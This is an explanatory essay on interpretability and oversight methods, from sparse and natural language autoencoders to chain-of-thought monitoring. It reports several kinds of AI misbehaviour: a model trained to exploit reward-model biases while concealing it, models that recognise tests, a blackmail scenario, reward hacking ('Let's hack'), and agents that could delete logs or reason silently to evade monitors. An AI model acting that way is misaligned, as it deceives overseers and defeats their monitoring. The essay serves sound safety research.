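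The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe succeeds by combining many concepts. Or it may have one that the autoencoder failed to learn. Smith and colleagues could not tell which, but they took the result as evidence against autoencoders as a practical tool and made research on them a lower priority. They still found autoencoders helpful for debugging, since the features had quickly exposed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* similarly reports that autoencoders occasionally beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement.

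A probe like this could help an overseer by checking every request with little computation and raising an alarm. But it would not show how the model reached its answer, and to build it, someone would first have to know what to look for and collect examples of it.

### Translating activations into sentences

Another approach is to have a language model describe the activations in words. *LatentQA* trained a model to answer open-ended questions about activations, but this kind of training needs activations whose contents somebody already knows. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the problem by using two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z, a few short paragraphs long. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

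‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when its description leads to a better reconstruction. As Anthropic explains, nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, so the quality of the reconstruction stands in for accuracy.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and in some early runs they became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The team now begins by training both copies on ordinary summaries, which has so far kept the descriptions in normal language. The team also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

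The team also tested whether the information in a description affected the model's behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

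The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records included a reference to a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than details, and statements that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. But the researchers know this only because they can compare the descriptions with the text, and they have no such check on statements about what the model believes or intends.

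This is a serious difficulty for one of the most valuable uses, finding out whether a model suspects it is being tested. If a model behaves well only under test, its safety results are worthless. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected anything. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, as they should if the method works. But on a blackmail scenario the method found less suspicion than the model had openly written, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to sample a long response well. The rates are therefore better for comparing tests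 than for estimating what the model believes.

Descriptions can also lead researchers to causes they had not considered. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it switched language. The team searched the training data for a flaw and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies.

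In an auditing experiment, researchers trained a model on an invented academic paper about 52 supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. AI agents equipped with natural language autoencoders could identify the cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The agents' success depended on which layer the natural language autoencoders described, because descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the scoring system behind them.

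The method also takes a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical.

### Unspoken words inside the model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a cheaper way to get words out of activations. It corrects a weakness of the logit lens, which assumes that every layer uses the same directions for the same words. That is roughly true of the late layers, but in earlier ones the results are unreadable. The new method, the Jacobian lens, first translates a layer's directions into those of the final layer with a matrix:

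J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

The derivative measures how a slight change to the chosen layer changes the final residual stream at the same position or later ones. Averaging it over 1,000 texts separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one context. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words.

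To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on another model showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, the order in which a person would calculate them.

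Only about 25 of these word directions are active at a time, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. Yet this kind of reasoning depends heavily on them. In another experiment with 90 questions, the researchers split the model's representation of the unspoken concept into a part made of word directions and a remainder. Swapping the word part changed the answer as expected 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the remainder, which contained most of the variance, did so 28 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent when the researchers held the word part fixed.

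Other tasks hardly use the word directions. The team gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The team compares this to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of its contents available for deliberate thought and speech while most processing goes on separately. They take no position on whether language models have experiences.

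This is encouraging for an overseer because some silent reasoning already takes place in something close to human vocabulary. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model recognised an artificial scenario, and removing the directions for those words sometimes made the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. But Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that every dangerous plan would appear in the lens. A well-practised bad habit might bypass the word directions, just as continuing in Spanish does. A concept without a one-token name may not show up clearly. And a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them.

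Independent evidence is still limited. Anthropic's researchers developed the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders, and tested them mainly on the company's own models. *J-Space*, a walkthrough on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model. Researchers have begun to use similar tools on models that reason without words.

### How much of a model these methods explain

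Nobody appears to have measured what share of a leading model's behaviour researchers can explain. The closest figure comes from Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs worked best on short prompts. Researchers can explain more of what some small networks do, particularly those trained to keep most of their weights at zero.

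The natural language autoencoders recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in one layer's activations, where zero would mean guessing the average activation every time. That figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour they explain, because a description could recover most of an activation and still miss the part that determines the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found that word directions typically made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance in the representation of a concept. When they asked the model to think of something and name it, swapping this small part succeeded in changing the answer in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the other 93 per cent succeeded in 5 per cent.

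### Clearer, then more alien

Olah has conjectured that present methods will work better on more capable models, then worse. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long exchanges with Olah, but stressed that the post was his own interpretation. On this view, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat better ones are confusing because they lack the capacity for clean concepts and use muddled ones instead. As networks approach human ability, they settle on concepts much like those people use and become clearer. Beyond that, they may find better concepts that people don't have and become increasingly alien.

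Some results from 2026 fit the middle of this story. Exchanging unspoken concepts worked 54 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues tested this way, and 70 per cent on both larger ones. This is weak support, because the lens might simply suit the larger models better. Language models may also use human concepts because they learn from human writing and have to produce words, not because those concepts are the best available at their level of ability. The results from the natural language autoencoders are mixed. The one for Claude Opus 4.6 recovered less of the variance than those for two smaller models but did best on four of five tests of its descriptions, and the team warns that this was not a controlled comparison. None of these experiments is evidence about the alien stage, in which systems no longer use human concepts.

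People may have help reading such systems. One hope is that AI systems somewhat more capable than people will still think mostly in human concepts, so that people can oversee them and then use them to help read the next ones. Natural language autoencoders are an early step toward this, since one copy of a model describes another's activations and AI agents can use the descriptions in an audit.

But the verbaliser is itself a neural network that nobody can easily read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it could make its own inferences and describe things the activation doesn't contain. Its descriptions are also limited to human language. If a superintelligence used a concept that would take a person years to learn, a short description might be misleadingly simple or impossible to follow.

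Overseers could still test an AI reader without understanding everything it reads. They could edit its description, turn the edited version back into activations, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted, as the researchers did with the rabbit and the mouse. That test was easy to judge because anyone can see which word ends a line. A test would be much harder to judge if the description were about a plan whose effects only another superintelligence could foresee.

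## Networks built to be readable, 2020 to 2026

The methods described so far try to interpret a network after it has been trained. Some researchers instead constrain the network during training so that at least part of it is readable. The constraint prevents the network from learning some solutions, which may have been more accurate or needed less computation.

### Concepts first, then the answer

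Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to grade arthritis from knee X-rays in two stages. The first stage, g, turns an X-ray x into scores for ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second stage, f, receives only those scores:

concepts = g(x)

grade = f(concepts)

Everything in the X-ray that influences the grade has to pass through the ten scores, which is why this is a bottleneck. The training data include radiologists' own scores for each concept. In one version, training minimises

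error in the grade + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts count.

Suppose the second stage computes 0.6 × spurs + 0.8 × narrowing, and the first stage gives a patient 2 for spurs and 1 for narrowing. The grade is then 2.0. If a radiologist sees that the spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that score to 0, and the grade drops to 0.8. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections. When they replaced two of the ten scores with a radiologist's, the typical error fell from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

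The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. The typical error was 0.418 for the best bottleneck models and 0.441 for an ordinary network, and one bottleneck model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary one. The bottleneck models were less accurate than the ordinary network on photographs of 200 bird species. Using 112 concepts such as wing colour, the best one misidentified 19.9 per cent of the birds and two stricter versions about 24 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network. When the team moved the birds to unfamiliar backgrounds, the bottleneck models misidentified 48 to 50 per cent and the ordinary network 63 per cent.

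A score may not measure the concept it is named after. When the team gave the X-ray concepts too little weight in training, replacing the predicted scores with the true values made the grades slightly less accurate, because the second stage had learned to use scores that did not match their concepts. Later researchers call one form of this problem concept leakage, in which a score carries information beyond its label.

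Even an accurate name doesn't explain the first stage. That stage is an ordinary image network, so the radiologist can learn that it detected a bone spur but not what in the image led it to that conclusion.

Somebody also has to supply the concepts. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that labels for concepts are harder to get than labels for the final answer. This has become easier for images, because models trained on pictures and text together can now label the concepts in place of people, as *CHOQOLATE* (2026) explains. An incomplete list of concepts is harder to fix. If two birds differ only in a feature that nobody listed, the second stage can't tell them apart. Koh and colleagues considered adding a side channel that carries information straight from the image to the answer. This could restore the accuracy, but a radiologist who edited "bone spur" couldn't rule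 out that the side channel was still passing on the same information.

### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

Nobody could list every concept a language model needs, so a bottleneck for language has to leave room for unnamed concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model with 8 billion weights that the company called the first inherently interpretable language model. But the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, cites earlier attempts at a much smaller scale.

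Guide Labs began with software that extracted tags from millions of documents and merged them into 33,732 concepts. Another model then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts. Steerling-8B itself is a diffusion language model, which means that it learns to fill in masked tokens and can work on several at once. Its 32 transformer layers produce a list of numbers, h, at each position. An added module then splits the list into three parts:

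h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts. The second, u, is a similar sum for about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own. The third, ε, is the remainder. Since the model's final step only multiplies and adds, the score of every possible token is exactly the sum of contributions from the individual concepts and the remainder. When a user asked whether to put all his savings into one stock, the named concepts that contributed most to one part of the reply were "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

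Both u and ε work as side channels. Because ε is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to the original h, so the module blocks no information. When Guide Labs removed ε from a smaller model, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, levelled off at about 31 per cent instead of 36. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The company kept ε but randomly dropped it during training to discourage the model from relying on it. In the finished model, concepts account for 88 per cent of the size of the contributions to token scores, but that figure includes the unnamed concepts.

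The layers that compute h are still a learned transformer, and they hold nearly all the weights. If Steerling-8B completed the sentence about the bank, the module might show that concepts of debt and refusal led to the next word, but not how the layers below had weighed the applicant's debts against her income.

A pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training the model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. Guide Labs' steering tests partly answer this objection. Researchers added a concept's direction to the model's activations, and another model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality. After the main training run, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, and about a third of the concepts never became active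 however strongly the researchers steered. Describing the concept in the prompt instead scored 0.91 and 1.59. Guide Labs then trained the model specifically to respond to steering, and the steering scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. The directions therefore affect what the model writes, but a response learned through separate training is weaker evidence of how the model uses the same concepts without steering.

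To measure how much the module reduces capability, the company trained small models with and without it. It reports a small, fixed change in how quickly the models improve with computing power. The largest of these runs used about a 250th of the computation that went into Steerling-8B, so applying the result to that model requires a long extrapolation. Taken literally, the fitted curves imply that the readable models would overtake the ordinary ones. Guide Labs attributes the readable models' steeper improvement to the smallest of them, which perform worse because the concept module is so large relative to the rest of the network.

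The company compared the full-size model, Steerling-8B, with six open models of similar size from other developers, most of them released in 2023 or 2024. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven tests, and the others ranged from 48.2 to 67.3 per cent. The other models were trained on different data with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the differences in score can't be attributed to the concept module alone.

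### Removing most of the connections

Making the layers themselves readable takes much more compute. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a transformer's weights to zero, which removes the corresponding connections. An ordinary "dense" model uses nearly all its weights. Neurons with few connections have less opportunity for superposition, in which many features share the same neurons.

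The team trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models.

The researchers then looked for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. One of their 20 tasks was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could keep the error below a target. It switched off the rest by freezing them at their average activation, so that they no longer responded to the input. The circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well. A model maintained its performance on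 the task when only the circuit was left on, and did much worse when only the circuit was disabled.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, attention uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second's as a value, so the final position finds the opening mark and copies its type.

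Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and uses a high average as the sign of a nested list. The average falls as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that a long enough list would make the model leave out the second bracket. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. The circuit let the researchers predict a failure before anyone had observed it, which is close to what an overseer would want from a readable network.

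*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, suggests that this readability extends to single connections. It found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually, far more than in a dense model.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A researcher needed about a day to understand each of the three circuits they studied by hand, and the more complicated circuits still contained neurons with several functions. The team concluded that training a readable model at the frontier of capability this way would be infeasible. They also acknowledged that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no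 simple description, in which case sparsity wouldn't help much, however much computation was available.

### Separating knowledge from action

Other proposals divide the system into parts with different jobs and try to make the most important parts readable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model generates theories to account for the data, and its inference engine uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

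One intended use is as a guardrail for a separate AI agent. Suppose the agent wants to delete some old backups. The Scientist AI gives a probability of 0.7 to the theory that they are duplicates, in which case deletion has a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm. It gives 0.3 to the theory that they hold the only copy of some records, which would raise the chance to 20 per cent. The overall risk is

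0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.067

or 6.7 per cent. If the overseers have set a limit of 2 per cent, the guardrail blocks the deletion. A system that considered only its favourite theory would have allowed it.

An overseer could read the theories and their probabilities, and ask for more detail on any step. Neural networks would still do the approximate inference, so she could see that the first theory had a probability of 0.7 and dispute it, but the weights behind that number would be as hard to read as any others. Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be interpretable for the same reasons that human scientific theories are. They also argue that more computing power would bring the probabilities closer to the single correct answer defined by the training objective. Both claims are hard to assess because the 2025 paper is a research plan, with no trained system to measure. Bengio founded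 a non-profit, LawZero, in the same year to pursue the plan.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, set out the "guaranteed safe AI" programme, which relies less on reading the AI. It has three components: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification that states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

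For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might require the daily chance of a dangerous drop to stay below one in a million. The pump's controller could be an unreadable neural network, as long as the verifier could prove that it met this limit. But if the world model leaves out the effect of a fever, the proof is unreliable for a patient who has one. Overseers would therefore need to understand the world model and the specification very well. People can write both for a pump, but for an AI that acts throughout the economy, they would probably need other AI systems to learn much of the world model, which could make it hard to read as well.

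Proofs about small networks already exist. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Each network had 300 neurons, and the people who wrote the property already knew what the network should advise.

### Whether anyone would pay for it

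Developers of readable systems have to compete with developers who don't accept these constraints. Koh and colleagues recall that early concept-based systems for recognising faces and animals lost out to ordinary neural networks, which were more accurate. Hand-written rules had lost out in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues describe today's AI companies as competing fiercely, and expect the competition to favour more autonomous systems too. A competitor could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding back the results.

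The measured increase in computation makes this a serious objection to weight sparsity. At 100 to 1,000 times the computation, a $100 million training run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and every answer afterwards would also cost more.

However, a readable model might not have to replace the capable one if it can help explain it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They edited the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark where it should have written a double one. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and a sparse partner for a whole frontier model would be just as enormously expensive to train. The team suggests training one only on a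 narrow subject, such as deception. That should be cheaper, but deception may be harder to separate from the rest of a model's behaviour than quotation marks are.

Developers could also reserve readable systems for decisions where a mistake would do great harm. A readable system worked well for the knee X-rays, where doctors had already agreed on the concepts and the bottleneck lost no accuracy. For the birds, even a long list of concepts fell short, and many of a superintelligence's most consequential decisions would have no agreed list. A guardrail avoids some of this difficulty because a company can keep its unreadable agent and only add checks. But the guardrail would probably need a model of the world about as good as the agent's to predict what a very capable agent's actions would do.

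The overhead may also fall. In Guide Labs' design the concept module makes up about 89 per cent of a model with 10 million weights and 4 per cent of Steerling-8B, and the company expects less than 1 per cent at frontier scale. This calculation assumes a fixed number of concepts, though the company hopes to have millions eventually. More importantly, the module adds little overhead partly because it labels only the end of the computation. Gao and colleagues, who made the layers themselves readable, see considerable room for better software but don't expect sparse models ever to be nearly as efficient as dense ones. Low overhead for concept modules is therefore little reason to expect low overhead for making the underlying reasoning readable.

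Bengio and colleagues think that only global coordination can resolve this kind of competition. They hope that governments will agree on rules more easily if a safer kind of AI can deliver many of the same benefits. A readable design would have to perform well enough that people would lose little by giving up its rivals. Of the systems measured here, only the X-ray grader clearly performs that well.

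## Why language models came to reason in words, 2017 to 2025

While some researchers were designing networks to be readable, the leading language models became partly readable through two decisions that had almost nothing to do with oversight. Engineers chose the transformer because it trains quickly, and they later had it write out intermediate steps because this improved its answers.

### Giving up the hidden state

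Before 2017, the leading systems for translating and modelling language were mostly recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it, called the hidden state:

new state = f(old state, next token)

A recurrent network updates its state once per token, so by the thousandth token the state has gone through a thousand updates in a row. The network can therefore carry out a long serial computation without writing a word. But each update has to wait for the one before it, so extra chips do little to speed up training on a long text.

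The hidden state also tended to lose information from early in the text, and engineers had added attention to recurrent networks to compensate, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence and kept the attention. The resulting design, the transformer, can work on every position at once during training because the software already has the whole text. Attention compares every pair of positions, which for a thousand tokens means up to a million comparisons, but chips do these in parallel. The larger of the team's two models trained for three and a half days on eight chips. It beat the best earlier system at translating English into German, using about 30 per cent as much computation.

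Vaswani and colleagues mentioned that their design might be easier to interpret. They meant that people could see which words the attention layers connected, since their model translated sentences and wrote no reasoning.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal later argued in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that transformers' parallelism limits what they can compute, and that any architecture people can train at massive scale will probably have similar limits. If so, developers who want a model to do long serial reasoning without writing it out may have to give up some training speed.

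### Worked examples, then rewards

By 2022 language models wrote fluently but often failed at problems that take several steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) improved their answers without further training by placing a few worked examples before the question. One example asked how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. The usual kind of example gave only the answer, 11, while the new kind first explained that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The team then asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 after the usual kind of example, but after the new kind it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

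With eight such examples, the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Only models with roughly 100 billion weights or more benefited, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps. The team also had models write a row of dots instead of the steps, or write the steps after the answer. Neither did better than answering directly, so the gain seems to have depended on writing the actual steps before the answer. One of four attractions Wei and colleagues listed was that the text suggested how the model might have reached its answer, though they added that fully describing the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

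Reinforcement learning made written reasoning much longer and more useful. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. OpenAI published few details of the training, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1*.

DeepSeek started with a pretrained model and gave it problems with checkable answers. An early version, R1-Zero, received a reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between two markers. The company deliberately set no other conditions on the reasoning, because it suspected that human patterns of thought might hold the model back. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and the training algorithm compared each one with the rest:

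advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all 16 have the right format, each correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes every token in the correct responses, including the reasoning, somewhat more likely, and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its responses grew steadily longer over the same period, although it was not rewarded for length. The model began to check its work and try alternatives, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often.

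The reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero model was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its next model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This reward made the model slightly less accurate, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text.

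### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Written steps help partly because a transformer can return a late layer's result to an early layer only as a token. The activations at each layer and position depend only on the layer below, at the same position or earlier ones:

h(layer, position) = F(h(layer − 1, 1), …, h(layer − 1, position))

Information can therefore move to a later position, but it also moves up a layer each time. A computation in a 60-layer network can take at most 60 such steps before it reaches the top.

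Suppose a 60-layer network works out an intermediate result at layer 50. Later positions can use that result only in layers 51 to 60, so it can support at most ten more steps, however many tokens the model processes. If the model writes the result down, the next pass can use it in all 60 layers. A line of reasoning 600 layers long therefore has to go through written tokens at least nine times.

Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as the transformer's working memory for this reason. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compare each written token to a recurrent state. The transformer lacked the hidden state of older networks, and chains of thought gave it something similar in a form people can read.

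### Shuffling five cards

Theorists have tried to establish which problems need this. One standard example is applying a long list of permutations, or shuffles, in order. Take five cards in the order ABCDE, and write each shuffle as five numbers that give the old position of each card in the new order. The shuffle 2 3 1 4 5 gives BCADE. Next, 1 2 3 5 4 swaps the last two cards, which gives BCAED. Then 5 1 2 3 4 moves the last card to the front, which gives DBCAE. Someone who writes down the order after every shuffle can follow a list of any length.

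A transformer can add up a long list of numbers in very few layers, because attention can combine them all at once and their order doesn't matter. Combining a list of shuffles is harder because their order matters. Nobody has found a way to do it for lists of any length with a fixed number of layers and a network of reasonable size, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that if the theorists are right, a transformer that answers immediately will fail on long enough lists. A transformer can handle a list of any length if it can write a number of tokens proportional to the list's length before answering.

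Li and colleagues' main theorem, which is more general, is that a transformer that writes T tokens can carry out any computation that takes about T elementary operations, or "gates", such as AND and NOT. They prove this by describing a network that writes the result of one gate per token. At each step, attention fetches the gate's inputs from the text, and the rest of the network computes the gate's output.

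Very short chains add little. Ten yes-or-no tokens have only 1,024 possible versions, so a wide network could in effect try them all in parallel and keep the one that is consistent. Merrill and Sabharwal found that a transformer's power depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, the model can track any process with a fixed number of states, such as the shuffling of five cards, which have 120 possible orders. If it can grow as any fixed power of that length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a practical method. They add that running a large model that many times would probably be infeasible. Their constructions assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified transformer.

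Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers to shuffle five items. Without a chain, accuracy mostly stayed near 20 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. With a chain, even shallow networks learned the task. The chains might have helped by giving the networks more information to learn from, so the team trained other networks to predict the running order at every position without being able to write it down and read it back. These networks also failed on the harder versions.

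*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a network can get in one pass, using a similar task with 60 possible arrangements. Networks with two layers kept track for about 8 shuffles, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight for about 110. Networks that wrote a chain solved every sequence of up to 128 shuffles, the longest tested. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with meaningless filler, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the same as the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing.

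### What the theorems leave open

These results are asymptotic. They show that a network with a given number of layers will fail on a long enough list, but they don't give that length for a real model, and it could be very long. A network could combine a thousand shuffles pairwise in ten rounds, and a model with 60 layers might well have enough layers for that. Other problems probably can't be sped up this much. Li and colleagues also tested repeated squaring, for which cryptographers conjecture that no parallel method is much faster than taking the steps one at a time.

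The theorems also concern what some setting of the weights could do, and training may not find that setting. Today's models need written steps for much shorter problems than the theory requires. When He and colleagues described the 60-arrangement task in words to Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, it got 62 per cent of the four-step problems right with its chain. With filler or no chain, none of the Qwen3 models they tested scored above 3 per cent, though four steps should fit easily into dozens of layers. The models did equally badly on two variants that a shallow network could in theory solve at any length. Their dependence on text must therefore come partly from their training, and different training might reduce it.

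The same experiment on ordinary mathematics suggests how much current models rely on their chains. Erasing the chain lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the 2024 AIME by 82 percentage points. On MATH-500, a broader set of problems, four models lost between 52 and 60 points. Without a chain, the largest solved a third of the problems and the weakest 13 per cent. Larger models could evidently solve more problems without a chain, but they also solved more with one, so the share of problems that needed the chain stayed about the same.

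For an overseer, the biggest gap is that none of the theorems guarantees readable text, so a transformer could satisfy them all while reasoning in a code people can't read. The chain in Li and colleagues' proof is a string of zeros and ones that would mean nothing to a reader without a diagram of the circuit. He and colleagues state explicitly that their results don't require the chain to be faithful or human-readable.

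### The habit of using ordinary words

Models can be expected to reason in readable text because they pick up a habit of ordinary usage in pretraining, called the natural-language prior. Reinforcement learning starts from this habit. At first it can reward only chains of thought that the model already writes occasionally, and nearly all of those are in ordinary language. A private code would have to arise by chance and help the model get correct answers before training could strengthen it, so a sudden switch to one is unlikely, though gradual change is still possible.

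R1-Zero is evidence that the habit is strong but has limits. After 10,400 training steps with no reward for clarity, the model still reasoned in recognisable English and Chinese, but it mixed the two. DeepSeek penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy, which would tend to preserve its original language. But the company replaced the reference with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow a drift but not stop it. Earlier experiments that Korbak and colleagues cite also found that rewarding only outcomes can pull language models away from legible English.

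Korbak and colleagues describe an "externalized reasoning property" that has two parts. For sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand that chain. The first part depends on the architecture and the second on training, so a developer could undermine either one separately.

### A lucky accident that developers could undo

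In the July 2025 paper, about 40 authors, many of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argued that readable reasoning gives overseers an unusual opportunity. An automated monitor can read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of sabotage or cheating, so that overseers can block the action or look more closely. Models that misbehave in tests have often written things like "Let's hack" beforehand. In his November talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) said it was lucky that models reason in readable text. He recalled that ten years earlier, people in the field had expected AI agents to reason in high-dimensional vector spaces, which would have left overseers with only the agents' behaviour to examine.

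The paper separates two reasons why a monitor might work. Models can't complete some tasks without writing out their reasoning, and on other tasks they tend to write it out even when they don't need to. For example, an AI agent could delete a log of its mistakes with one command, and it might do so without writing why. Planning a break-in across several computer networks, while avoiding detection at each stage, would probably take far more serial reasoning than fits in one pass through the model. A monitor therefore has a much better chance of catching the break-in plan, even if the agent would prefer to hide it, but can catch the deletion only as long as the agent keeps up its habit of explaining itself.

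The case for monitoring is therefore strongest if the worst harms require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many do, especially those involving planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they call this an open question. They also don't know how many of monitoring's successes so far came from models needing to write out their reasoning, rather than just tending to. Even on a hard task, an agent might write only the harmless part of its reasoning and work out the rest in its activations. As models become able to do more in a single pass, fewer tasks will require them to write anything.

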